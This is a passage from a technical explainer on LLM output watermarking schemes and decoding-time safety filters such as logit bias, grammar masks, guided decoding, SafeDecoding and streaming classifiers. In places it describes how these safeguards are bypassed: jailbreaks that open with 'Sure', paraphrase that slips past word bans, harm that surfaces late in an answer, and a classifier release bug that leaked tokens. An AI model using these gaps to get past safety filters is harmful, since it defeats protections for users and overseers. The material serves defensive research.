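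The method also has a distorting setting, in which more than two candidates compete in each match. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, and three candidates are drawn for a match. If both tokens have the same $g$, the likelier one wins 90% of the time. If only the likelier token has $g = 1$, it wins unless all three draws are the other token, so it wins 99.9% of the time. If only the likelier token has $g = 0$, it wins only when all three draws are that token, which happens 72.9% of the time. Averaged over the four possible pairs of $g$ values, the likelier token wins 88.2% of the time, so the unlikely token gains almost two percentage points at every such step. This setting makes the mark stronger, but SynthID-Text then behaves more like a green list, and the phrase "distortion-free" applies only to the setting with two candidates.

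### What exactly stays unchanged

All these calculations average over keys, but a provider uses one key for a long time and for all its users. The weakest version of the guarantee is that the next token, given the text so far, has the model's probability when averaged over all keys. This is still useful with one key, because each new context window produces new values, much as a new key would. In a long and varied text, the lucky and unlucky draws even out.

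The per-answer guarantee covers a complete answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Its probability, averaged over keys $k$, has to match the model's:

$$\mathbb{E}_k\big[P_{\text{marked}}(y \mid x, k)\big] = P_{\text{model}}(y \mid x).$$

A repeated window can change the probabilities of a whole answer even when each token, taken alone, keeps the probability the model gave it. Suppose an answer reaches the words "the sky was" twice, and both times the model gives "grey" and "overcast" a probability of 50% each. Without a watermark, the answer contains "grey" both times in a quarter of cases, "overcast" both times in another quarter, and one of each in the remaining half. Under Aaronson's rule, with a window of three tokens, the second occurrence gets the same values of $R$ as the first, so the same word is chosen again. Half of all keys therefore produce "grey" twice, and the other half produce "overcast"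 twice.

Even a scheme that gives each answer the right distribution can distort the distribution across many answers. Suppose 10,000 people send the same request for a cat's name, and the model gives "Luna" a probability of 30%. About 3,000 of them should get Luna, but with one key and Aaronson's rule, all 10,000 get the same name. The per-answer guarantee still holds because that name would be Luna under 30% of keys. A guarantee across many answers would require the whole collection to look like the model's ordinary output. Cryptographers call such schemes undetectable, and in *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass ask how far they can work when the text has little entropy.

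### Masking repeated windows

Dathathri and colleagues restore the per-answer guarantee with repeated context masking. The software keeps a list of the windows it has already used in the current answer. It applies the watermark the first time a window occurs and uses ordinary random numbers if the window occurs again. The detector counts each combination of window and token only once. The same correction protects a green-list detector from repetitive human writing.

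Masked positions carry no mark, and how much signal this loses depends on the text. In May 2026, Sander and colleagues left masking out of most of their TextSeal tests because windows of three or more tokens rarely repeated. Their follow-up paper examined long reasoning traces of up to 2,048 tokens, in which a model works through a problem before answering. With a three-token window, 16% of positions repeated an earlier window when the model was answering everyday questions and 34% when it was writing code, so masking loses a substantial part of the signal in these traces.

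AutoMark, a 2026 system by Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev for finding watermarks through automated research, avoids most of this loss by continuing the race. In the example, the second token finished after 0.35 units of time. By then the first token had covered 0.18 of its lane of 0.51, and the third had covered 0.07 of its lane of 0.92. The remaining lengths, 0.34 and 0.85, have the same distribution as fresh lanes, because lane lengths are exponentially distributed and the distance a token has already covered doesn't change the odds of how far it still has to go. If the same window occurs again, the losing tokens can continue from where they were, and only the winner needs a new lane. Every position then carries a mark, and the answer still has the right distribution.

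Sander and colleagues compared the two rules on these reasoning traces. Continuing the race raised the share of texts detected by 3.8 percentage points at 256 tokens for everyday questions, and by 7.6 points at 512 tokens for code.

Neither rule provides the guarantee across many answers, because each answer starts with an empty list of windows. A provider could keep one list for all answers, but the common windows would be on it within minutes, and most ordinary prose would then go unmarked.

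### Why the answers come out alike

Under Aaronson's rule, the same prompt and key give the same text, because they determine the first token, which then enters the window used to choose the next, and so on to the end. A user who presses "regenerate" therefore gets the same answer again. In a chat, the prompt usually ends with the same formatting markers for everyone. Unless the software treats the opening separately, the first token of every reply then gets the same values of $R$, whatever the question, and openings with a high $R$ appear too often for all users.

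The rule can also trap a text in a loop. If a window recurs and the probabilities are similar, the rule picks the same token again, so the next window recurs too. Masking breaks such loops. It also lets a regenerated answer differ from the original, starting at the first masked position, but the text before that is still identical.

The obvious remedy is to let some ordinary randomness back in. It costs detectability, and the exchange rate follows from a short calculation. Write $q_k$ for the next-token distribution under key $k$. If a scheme is distortion-free, the average of $q_k$ over all keys is the model's own distribution $p$, and then

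$$\mathbb{E}_k\big[D(q_k\,\|\,p)\big] = H(p) - \mathbb{E}_k\big[H(q_k)\big],$$

provided that both sides use the same base for the logarithm. On the left is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence one token gives to an ideal detector that knows both the key and the model's probabilities. On the right is the entropy that the key removes. An actual detector does not know the probabilities and gets less. Sander and colleagues prove the general statement that no distortion-free scheme can extract more evidence per token than the entropy it removes.

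Aaronson's rule removes all of the entropy, because no randomness remains once the key is fixed. A scheme that keeps half the entropy loses at least half of the evidence that an ideal detector could have used, and a poorly designed one can easily lose more.

In *TTMark*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) try to strengthen the signal by marking two adjacent tokens together. They treat each pair as a single choice from $V^2$ possibilities, where $V$ is the vocabulary size, and keep the pair's joint probabilities unchanged. They report better detection across several models and three distortion-free schemes, especially where entropy is low. A pair has no more entropy than the first token plus the second given the first, so the improvement must come from a score that uses more of that entropy.

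### TextSeal's coin flip

Meta's TextSeal uses two secret keys. At every step, the software picks the second key with probability $\alpha$ and the first key otherwise, then applies Aaronson's rule with the chosen key. The rule preserves the model's probabilities with either key, so choosing between the keys at random preserves them too. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives Aaronson's original method, and $\alpha = 0.5$ makes both keys equally likely to be used.

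The three-token example shows how much variety the coin flip restores. In ordinary sampling, two answers that have been identical so far pick the same next token with probability $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$. Under Aaronson's rule, they always pick the same one. With the coin flip at $\alpha = 0.5$, they use the same key half the time and must agree. The other half of the time they agree with probability 0.38 on average, so the overall probability is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.38 = 0.69$. Two answers therefore usually diverge within a few uncertain tokens. However, a user can see at most two different next tokens at any one step, even if the model gives fifty tokens equal probability.

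The second key also helps with repeated windows. The software can use one key the first time a window occurs and the other key the second time, so it doesn't have to fall back on unmarked sampling until the third occurrence.

Detection is weaker because the key that produced each token cannot be determined, so the detector averages the scores for both keys. Only one of the two scores carries signal, which halves the average excess over unmarked text. The random fluctuation also falls, but only by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore lower by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ than if the key were known, and it would take about twice as much text to make up for it.

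### AutoMark's blend of keyed and fresh noise

AutoMark keeps a single key and adds fresh randomness to the values themselves. As Sander and colleagues restate the method, the software replaces each $R_v$ with

$$\tilde R_v = \Phi\Big(\rho\,\Phi^{-1}(R_v) + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\eta_v\Big)$$

and then runs the race as before. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a value on the bell curve into a number between 0 and 1, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts it back. The $\eta_v$ are fresh random draws from the bell curve, one for each token, and $\rho$ sets how much weight the key gets. Statisticians call this construction a Gaussian copula.

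For the same three tokens with $\rho = 0.8$, the fresh draws might be 0.5, −1.5 and 1.0. The second token's keyed value of 0.9 corresponds to 1.28 on the bell curve. Multiplying that by 0.8 and adding 0.6 times −1.5 gives 0.13, so the token's new $R$ is 0.55. The first token rises from 0.6 to 0.69 and the third from 0.4 to 0.65. The final values are $0.69^2 = 0.48$, $0.55^{3.33} = 0.14$ and $0.65^5 = 0.12$, so the sampler picks the first token. With other fresh draws, it could still have picked the second.

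The squares of the two weights add up to one, so the blended value follows the same bell curve as before, and $\tilde R_v$ is again uniform between 0 and 1. This is all the proof for Aaronson's rule requires, so the scheme is distortion-free for every $\rho$. The key has no influence on $\tilde R_v$ at $\rho = 0$ and fully determines it at $\rho = 1$.

The detector has no access to the fresh noise, so it only checks whether the keyed values $R$ are higher than expected by chance. It scores only one key, so the signal isn't diluted as it is with the coin flip. TextSeal2, Meta's successor to TextSeal, merges its two keys into one set of values and applies the same blend.

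The setting $\rho$ is easier to interpret by the share of a token's entropy it removes. According to Sander and colleagues, values of about 0.64, 0.81 and 0.93 remove roughly 30%, 50% and 70%, almost regardless of the distribution's shape, as long as many tokens are possible.

### textGrain's entropy budget

OpenAI's textGrain starts with the share of entropy to remove and calculates the probabilities from that share. Xiang Li, whose team designed it, told 樊 that some earlier schemes also kept part of the randomness, but their strength settings didn't directly specify how much randomness they removed.

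Li's example is a sentence about the weather that can end in "warm" or "cold", with a 50% chance of each. Half of the keys raise "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. The average is still 50%, and under any one key both words remain possible. The original choice has one bit of entropy and a 70–30 choice has 0.88, so the key has removed 12%. For two equally likely words, the shares work out as follows:

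| Share of entropy removed | Chance of the favoured word | Chance that two answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 12% | 70% | 58% |
| 25% | 79% | 66% |
| 50% | 89% | 80% |
| 75% | 96% | 92% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Removing a quarter of the entropy from a choice between two equally likely words makes one almost four times as likely as the other.

OpenAI announced the method in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, together with a technical report. The following steps come from restatements of the report's method by Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, and by Sander and colleagues, not from OpenAI's own text.

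The key and the context window first split the vocabulary into $B$ blocks. The probability of a block, $P_b$, is the sum of the probabilities of its tokens. The key also fills a table of $B$ rows and $m$ columns with pseudorandom numbers $G_{bj}$ from a Gumbel distribution, and selects one of the columns, each with the same chance. The software then has to decide how much probability each block should get in each column. It looks for a table of joint probabilities $\pi_{bj}$ that solves

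$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_{b,j} \pi_{bj}\, G_{bj} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j \pi_{bj} = P_b,\quad \sum_b \pi_{bj} = \frac{1}{m},\quad D\Big(\pi\,\Big\|\,\frac{P_b}{m}\Big) \le \beta\,H(p).$$

This is a version of the optimal transport problem, which originally dealt with moving goods from suppliers to customers at the lowest cost. Here the blocks supply probability, each column must receive the same amount, and $G_{bj}$ is the gain from sending a unit of probability from block $b$ to column $j$.

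The first condition makes the scheme distortion-free because, whatever the table contains, each block's probabilities across all the columns add up to the probability the model gave it. The last condition is the entropy budget. The divergence on its left measures how much the choice of column reveals about the block, which is the entropy that the key removes, and $\beta$ is the largest share of the token's entropy that the key may remove. With $\beta = 0$, every column has to contain the model's own block probabilities, and the text carries no mark.

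Once it has a solution, the software uses fresh randomness to draw a block from the selected column, then draws a token from that block in proportion to the model's probabilities. In Li's example, "warm" and "cold" would be in different blocks, and there would be two columns, one with 70% for "warm" and the other with 30%. If both words were in the same block, the key could not influence the choice between them. With 256 blocks and random assignment, a given pair of words shares a block once in 256 windows.

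The software solves the problem with Sinkhorn iterations. It starts with a table in which high values of $G$ get more weight, rescales the rows so that they add up to the block probabilities, then rescales the columns so that their sums are equal, and repeats this until both conditions hold closely enough. This calculation cannot start until the model has computed the next-token distribution, and the model cannot start its next step until the token is chosen, so the calculation adds directly to the waiting time. In their own implementation, with 256 blocks and 256 columns, Sander and colleagues measured 1 to 3 milliseconds per token, or 0.2 to 0.4 in a stripped-down version. For a 400-token reply, the slower version adds 0.4 to 1.2 seconds.

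Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that, with a fixed number of columns, there are heavily edited or very predictable texts in which a long enough passage would reveal Aaronson's mark but not textGrain's. They attribute this to the small number of columns, not the entropy budget, and construct a randomised version of Aaronson's rule that removes as much entropy as textGrain and remains detectable where textGrain is not. More columns would help, but a larger table takes longer to solve.

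### The samplers at equal variety

These schemes can be compared fairly only if their answers are equally varied, because any of them becomes easier to detect when its sampling is less random. Sander and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, answer everyday questions many times under the same key. They measured how many word sequences the answers to each question shared, and adjusted the schemes so that they all had the same overlap. The detection rates below are for 200-token answers at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and each is given with half the width of its 95% interval.

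| Scheme | Source of variety | Strength setting | Answers detected | Extra work after the logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | Random draw after the tournament | Number of layers | 89% ± 3 | One update per layer |
| TextSeal | Choice between two keys | α | 81% ± 1 | None |
| AutoMark's blend | Fresh noise in every value | ρ | 91% ± 3 | None |
| textGrain | Random draw within a column | β | 89% ± 4 | Transport problem |

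Only the coin flip is clearly worse than the others. The other three are too close to rank, which is a good result for the tournament, the oldest of them. This seems to conflict with the TextSeal paper, which reported in May that TextSeal beat SynthID-Text at every level of variety. The May comparison used a larger Qwen model, answers of 400 tokens and a lower temperature. The later comparison also left out a refinement in TextSeal's detector that gives more weight to uncertain tokens. When Meta's team applied this refinement to all the schemes, they all improved and the ranking stayed the same, so TextSeal's earlier lead may have been partly due to the detector.

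AutoMark's blend and textGrain nearly tie because the blend is already close to the theoretical optimum. Sander and colleagues calculated, on 5,169 next-token distributions from the same Qwen model, that the blend reaches on average 97% of the best possible signal-to-noise ratio when the mark is weak. Solving an optimisation problem for every token can therefore improve that ratio by only a few percent.

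Rijo reports that in OpenAI's own tests, textGrain matched or beat the alternatives, including SynthID-Text, but OpenAI gave no figures. Meta, a competitor, got its figures by testing its own version of textGrain because OpenAI had not yet released the code, and OpenAI may use different settings in ChatGPT.

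## How do safety filters change which tokens a model can choose?

A safety filter lowers the probability of tokens that lead to unwanted text. Unlike a watermark, which can choose its favoured tokens at random, a filter has to distinguish good tokens from bad ones. The simplest filters use a fixed list, while the most elaborate estimate at every step how the whole answer will turn out.

### Banned tokens and fixed biases

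Developers who use OpenAI's API can add a fixed number between −100 and 100 to the logit of any token they name. A value of −100 nearly always blocks the token, and values closer to zero make it more or less likely. Suppose the developer of a recipe site wants the word "microwave" to appear more often, and the model gives that word a probability of 0.1% at some step. A bias of 1 raises this to 0.27%, a bias of 5 to 13% and a bias of 10 to 96%. This matches OpenAI's help page, which reports that a bias of 1 often had no visible effect, 5 worked, and 10 produced the word too often.

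The bias applies to tokens, not words. To stop a model from continuing "Once upon a" with "time", the developer has to ban two tokens, because "time" with a space in front is a separate entry in the vocabulary. With both banned, the model continued with "midnight dreary", from Poe's "The Raven". Blocking capitalized forms, plurals, misspellings and translations requires more bans, and the model can still spell out many banned words from smaller tokens.

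Banning every token in a forbidden word also blocks harmless words. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic". If the tokenizer splits it into "cat" and "atonic", banning the first token also removes "cat" and every other word that starts with that token. The researchers wanted to suppress clichés of AI prose, but banning the tokens of harmful text would do the same damage. When they banned the tokens of 8,000 such clichéd patterns in Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model, the quality of its stories fell to 28 out of 100, as graded by GPT-5. The stories were repetitive, misspelt and often incoherent.

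One sampler waits until a whole banned phrase has appeared, then goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. The reduction is adjustable, so "tapestry" can be rare in most text but still appear when a user asks for an essay about tapestries. With 8,000 patterns on the list, the sampler removed all of them, and the stories scored slightly higher than unfiltered ones. But going back so often cut generation speed by 69% to 96%, depending on the length of the list.

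Even when a filter bans a word perfectly, a model can express the same meaning in other words. If "pot" is banned, as in the example on OpenAI's help page, the recipe may say "saucepan" instead. That is fine for a cook without a pot, but the same kind of substitution would defeat a filter against a dangerous topic. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect using 194 Italian cards for the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using a list of related words. When the small model Gemma-3-4B was merely told which words to avoid, 91.2% of its descriptions followed the rules. Banning every token that matched a forbidden word's stem raised this to 98.5%. A version that backtracked after each complete forbidden word reached 96.4%, and its descriptions were easier to guess. A second model had the correct word among its ten best guesses 8.8%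 of the time, compared with 3.6% for descriptions from the model that was only given instructions.

A sentence made entirely of ordinary words can also be harmful. "She leaves for work at seven, and the back door doesn't lock" is harmless in a novel but dangerous in a reply to a stalker. A list of banned tokens is therefore useful mainly when the provider objects to the string itself, such as a slur.

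### Masks from a grammar or schema

A formal grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings are valid, for example as database queries. At each step of generation, serving software can use a parser to work out which tokens could still lead to a valid string, and ban all the others. The banned tokens therefore depend on the text so far.

According to *ExtractBench* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all let developers restrict a model's output to JSON, a common data format, that fits a given schema. The developer supplies the schema, which lists the required fields and their types, and the provider compiles it into a grammar. Each provider supports only part of the schema language, and large schemas cause problems. With a 369-field schema for the financial reports of US companies, none of the outputs were valid.

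A mask works best as a safety filter when there are only a few legitimate replies. If a bank's assistant may output only "show balance", "ask a colleague" or "decline", a mask makes any other reply impossible, whatever the user types. But the assistant can still pick the wrong reply, and if the schema has a free-text field, that field can contain anything.

### Why masking is not conditioning

A mask also changes the relative probabilities of the valid texts. Suppose that token A has a probability of 0.9 but leads to a valid text only one time in ten, while token B has a probability of 0.1 and always does. The mask permits both tokens because each can lead to a valid text, so A keeps its probability of 0.9. If the provider instead generated 100 complete texts without a mask and threw away the invalid ones, it would keep, on average, 9 that start with A and 10 that start with B. A's share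 would then be 9/19, or about 0.47.

The second procedure gives the model's distribution conditioned on validity. To get the same result one token at a time, the software would need

$$P(x \mid \text{text so far, valid}) \propto p(x)\cdot P(\text{valid} \mid \text{text so far}, x).$$

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, call the second factor the expected future grammaticality. It is the chance that the unmasked model would finish a valid text after writing $x$. A mask replaces this factor with 1 whenever it is above zero, however small.

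Masking can greatly distort a model's output. Park and colleagues asked the open model Mixtral for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then used a mask to enforce a grammar that permits only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1. With the mask, only 30% of the strings ended in 1, because the model started with 0 about half the time and then had to write four more zeros. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, for a model that picks 0 and 1 with equal probability, masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, although it is one of 17 equally likely valid strings.

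Software cannot calculate the second factor exactly, because it would have to add up the probabilities of all valid continuations. It can instead draw complete texts and discard the invalid ones. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of attempts this takes. After each attempt, the software records every token along the way that would have broken the grammar, and removes the probability of those invalid continuations from later attempts. The valid texts keep their correct relative probabilities. In a test where Llama-3.1-8B had to turn 1,034 questions into database queries, masking gave the right result for 52.5% and the new method for 57.8%. Plain redrawing was about as accurate as the new method but needed 2.06 attempts per question instead of 1.11.

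The method works poorly when the invalid texts have little in common. If a rule requires a certain token at position 20, each failed attempt rules out only one of a huge number of wrong texts. Harmful answers are probably closer to this case than to malformed queries, because they can begin in very many ways.

Özgü and colleagues estimate the second factor instead. For each grammar, they drew 1,000 unmasked texts from Mistral-7B and recorded the parser's state at every token and whether the finished text was valid. They then trained a very small model to predict validity from the parser's state and the next token, and added the logarithm of its prediction to the logits of the permitted tokens. On 12 of 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers, the simplest version that used all this information brought the distribution closer to the correct one than masking did. It also took 2.5 seconds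 per text, compared with 3.0 for masking, probably because it avoided some long forced endings. It did better than masking on three of four database tasks.

Two other approaches are more complex. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) looks ahead using a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model that makes summing over possible continuations manageable. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the language model with the mask in place, which loses the advantage of leaving the weights unchanged.

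Researchers disagree about how much masking harms ordinary answers. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcing a JSON grammar lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 points (a noisy estimate) on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 points on Llama-3.1-8B. Asking for JSON in the prompt without enforcing it changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. But *Constrained Decoding* (2026) found that masking consistently improved results when the prompt asked for the same format that the grammar enforced.

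The formula suggests that a mask should be harmless when the model would nearly always finish a valid text anyway. The second factor is then close to 1 for every likely token, so masking and conditioning agree. Describing the format in the prompt makes valid text more likely. But this can't be the full explanation, because most of Llama's loss came from enforcing the format rather than from asking for it.

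### Guided decoding from Bayes' rule

A parser can check a grammar at every token, but no parser can determine whether half an answer will turn out to be harmful. Guided decoding uses an estimate instead. Let $s$ be the text so far and $a$ the event that the finished answer is acceptable. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(x \mid s, a) = \frac{P(x \mid s)\; P(a \mid s, x)}{P(a \mid s)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate token $x$, so the software can leave it out and rescale at the end. Most versions also include an adjustable strength, $\alpha$:

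$$p'(x) \propto p(x)\cdot P(a \mid s, x)^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose that two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and that the answer will turn out acceptable with probability 0.1 after the first and 0.9 after the second. With $\alpha = 1$, the products are 0.06 and 0.36. Dividing each by their sum, 0.42, gives 0.14 and 0.86. Other strengths give the following:

| α | First token (acceptable 10% of the time) | Second token (acceptable 90% of the time) |
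|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | 14% | 86% |
| 2 | 2% | 98% |

The software adds $\alpha \ln P(a \mid s, x)$ to each token's logit. At $\alpha = 1$, this term is −2.30 for the first token and −0.11 for the second. Guided decoding is therefore a logit bias that the software recalculates for every token at every step.

Only $\alpha = 1$ follows from Bayes' rule. If the estimates were perfect, applying the rule at every step would give the same distribution as generating complete answers and discarding the unacceptable ones, but without wasting computation on discarded answers. No unacceptable answer could get through, because the answer is complete at the last token and the second factor is then either 0 or 1. In practice the estimates are imperfect, and a higher $\alpha$ makes the filter stricter but also moves the output further from the model's own distribution.

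### Estimating how an answer will end

The second factor can come from a classifier. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) labelled finished texts by whether they had the desired property, then gave every prefix of a text the same label as the whole. A classifier trained on these prefixes learned to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished one would have the property.

One test of FUDGE used the last two lines of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. Given the first of the two, GPT-2 Medium had to write a second line that rhymed, kept the metre and ended the sentence. It never succeeded on its own. Fine-tuning raised the success rate to 21%, and FUDGE raised it to 44%. In one case the line had to rhyme with "fear" after exactly ten syllables, and the model generated "pretty clear", with "pretty" filling the syllables before the rhyme. The lines written with FUDGE were less natural, though. Their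 perplexity rose from 44 to 71, and an automatic grammar score fell from 0.52 to 0.44.

The classifier has to score every candidate token separately. Yang and Klein limited the computation by using a small classifier and scoring only the model's 200 most likely tokens. Their method doesn't guarantee that the output has the desired property, because the classifier makes mistakes and the best token may not be among the 200.

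GeDi and DExperts score the whole vocabulary at once by comparing two sets of predictions, one for desirable text and one for undesirable text. Suppose the first gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the second gives it 0.1. GeDi uses Bayes' rule to estimate the chance that the text is desirable, which is 0.3/0.4, or 75%, if both kinds of text were equally likely beforehand. DExperts instead multiplies the main model's probability for the token by the ratio of the two predictions, here 3, raised to an adjustable power. Both methods require extra model runs for every token, although the extra models can be much smaller than the main one.

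*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) borrows the value function from reinforcement learning. The value of an unfinished answer is the score the finished answer will receive on average. If a safe answer scores 1 and an unsafe one 0, the value $V$ is the probability that the answer ends safely, which is the second factor again. A provider can train the scorer as in FUDGE, or train each of its predictions to match its own prediction one token later.

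The method multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\lambda V}$ instead of $V^{\alpha}$. With $\lambda = 2.75$, the two tokens in the example again end up with probabilities of 0.14 and 0.86. But this setting reduces the probability of a token that always leads to an unsafe answer by a factor of only about 16 relative to one that never does, whereas Bayes' rule would reduce it to zero.

### A safety-tuned copy of the model

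A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) noticed in *SafeDecoding* that even when a jailbreak worked and the model was about to begin with "Sure", words such as "Sorry" were still among its more likely tokens. Their filter makes those words more likely.

They first collected 36 harmful requests in 18 categories and had the model answer them. After using GPT-4 to select the answers that refused, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on these refusals. During generation, both models process the text. The software considers only tokens that rank highly in both, and gives each the weight

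$$p(x) + \alpha\,\big(p_{\text{safe}}(x) - p(x)\big),$$

where $p_{\text{safe}}$ comes from the copy. Suppose the original gives "Sure" 0.9 and "Sorry" 0.1, and the copy gives them 0.3 and 0.7. With $\alpha = 1$, the result is the copy's own distribution. With $\alpha = 1.2$, the filter goes further than the copy, to 0.18 for "Sure" and 0.82 for "Sorry". On a harmless request, the two models mostly agree, so little changes.

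This rule relies on the copy to refuse at the right moment rather than estimating how the answer will end. Running both models throughout would take a lot of computation and make the answers overcautious, so Xu and colleagues apply the filter only to the first few tokens, two in their illustration, and then let the original model continue alone. They tested it on five open models, most with about 7 billion parameters, against six kinds of jailbreak, and report that it beat six other defences with negligible extra computation and little loss of helpfulness.

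The shortcut works because many jailbreaks of the time succeeded by making the model start by eagerly agreeing to the request. An answer that begins harmlessly and becomes dangerous in its third paragraph would get past it. For a model that reasons before it answers, the software would also have to find where the answer begins.

*Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) describes SafeInfer, which likewise combines the distributions of several models. But SafeInfer also adds a vector to the model's internal state, so it can't work on the logits alone.

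### A threshold instead of a weight

Every method that reweights tokens also changes answers that would have been safe anyway. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) try to limit this by removing only tokens whose estimated value is below a threshold $c$. They estimate the value of each candidate token, as Controlled Decoding does, but the tokens that remain keep their original relative probabilities.

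With $c = 0.5$, the filter removes the first token in the earlier example, and the second token's probability rises from 0.4 to 1. With $c = 0.05$, the probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4. This filter is also a mask, but its list of forbidden tokens comes from an estimate of how the answer will end.

If the values are exact, the filter never makes answers less safe on average, and every unfinished answer it permits has at least a probability $c$ of ending safely. That is a weak promise at $c = 0.5$. The more useful result is a limit on needless interventions. Let $p$ be the probability that the unfiltered model answers a given prompt safely. Among answers that would have been safe, the share that the filter disturbs is at most

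$$\frac{c}{1-c}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1-p}{p}\right],$$

where the average is over the prompts behind those safe answers. If $p$ is 0.9 for every prompt, the limit is 11% at $c = 0.5$ and 2.8% at $c = 0.2$. If $p$ is only 0.5, the limit at $c = 0.5$ is 100%, which is no limit at all.

If an event eventually happens, a well-calibrated estimate of its probability will rarely have fallen very low beforehand. Learned estimates are not perfectly calibrated, so Einbinder and colleagues use a separate collection of safe answers to set a threshold at which the filter disturbs no more than a stated share of them.

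The scorer used by Einbinder and colleagues is a small network that reads the language model's internal state. The software draws several candidates at once and picks the first whose score reaches the threshold, or the highest-scoring one if none does. An answer can therefore still go wrong when every candidate is bad. The language model has to process each candidate before it can be scored, because the scorer needs the state that follows it. Einbinder and colleagues report that their method uses about as much computation as competing methods.

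They compared the filter with Controlled Decoding on three collections of prompts, using the same estimates for both:

| Prompts | Harmless answers, no filter | Controlled Decoding | Value filter | Safe answers the filter may disturb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% | up to 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% | up to 85% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% | up to 65% |

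As the last column shows, the filter that reached 93.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF was allowed to disturb up to 85% of the answers that were already safe. Controlled Decoding also ran at $\lambda = 0.2$, the weakest of the five strengths that Einbinder and colleagues tried in their other comparisons. With standard errors of 2 to 3 points, only the difference on PKU-SafeRLHF is clear. Llama-3.1-8B both labelled the training answers and judged the results, so the filter may partly have learned to match that model's judgments.

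In the fairer comparison, across all strengths, the value filter's answers stayed closest to the unfiltered ones at a given level of safety. The filter traded off safety and helpfulness about as well as the other methods, and sometimes better. Unlike them, it lost little helpfulness on answers that were already safe.

Scoring complete answers may still work better than guiding single tokens. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) combines a score for helpfulness with a penalty for harm, and uses a small set of examples to calculate how large the penalty must be to keep harm below a chosen limit. Applied token by token, this method has no exact guarantee. It worked best when the model generated several complete answers and the software kept the one with the highest score, which performed nearly as well as fine-tuning the model. But the provider has to generate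 all of those answers, and the user sees nothing until the software has chosen one. Using the classifier only to stop a bad answer midway takes much less computation, because it scores only the tokens the model actually chose.

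## How can a filter stop an answer while it is being written?

A streaming classifier scores each prefix of an answer (the text so far) as the model writes it. Depending on the score, the serving software shows the new text, holds it until more has arrived, goes back and samples it again, or ends the answer. If the classifier flags nothing, the answer is the same as it would have been without the filter.

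A filter that checks only the prompt would miss harm that appears late in the answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer drifts into production instructions after several paragraphs. A classifier that checks only the finished answer could catch this, but a chat user would already have read the instructions.

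### When to check and when to show

Software can check an unfinished answer after every token, after every sentence or at some other interval. A classifier built for complete texts has to start again from the beginning at each check. If it checks a 1,024-token answer every 32 tokens, it processes 16,896 tokens in total. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open safety classifiers from Alibaba's Qwen team. The streaming version keeps its intermediate results and classifies the text after every token, so it processes each token only once.

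A filter that checks an answer more often has to judge less complete text. In another example from Lenin and colleagues, an answer that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need" could become a refusal, a textbook overview or a recipe. *SentGuard* (2026) therefore checks whole sentences. The interface shows each sentence only after the guard has approved it, and the model writes the next one while the guard is checking.

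Holding text back delays the start of an answer but doesn't slow it down afterwards. At 50 tokens a second, a buffer of 40 tokens delays the start by 0.8 seconds. Without a buffer, some harmful text may appear on the screen before the guard reacts. An app can delete it, but the reader may already have copied it, and a program that receives the answer through an API may have stored it. The release mechanism needs testing too. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an attack on Anthropic's first streaming classifiers that seemed completely successful until the researchers found a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after a flag.

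A buffer can perfectly enforce a text rule that the provider can state exactly. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) presents software that holds back the piece of text that would complete a violation, with the same result as checking the whole answer before showing any of it. The software works only for a narrow policy and can't recognise a paraphrase.

Redrawing can save an answer that the software would otherwise have to end. Zhao and colleagues combined their guard with a system called CARE, which held back 40 tokens. When the guard flagged the text, CARE went back, prompted the model to reflect on the problem and tried again, up to five times. On a set of mostly harmful prompts, the share of safe answers from the small model Qwen3-4B rose from 64.7% to 95.7%, according to WildGuard, a separate guard. Under stricter judging by a larger Qwen model, the share rose from 47.5% to 85.7%.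 The retries made users wait for 70 extra tokens on average.

### Setting a threshold for hundreds of checks

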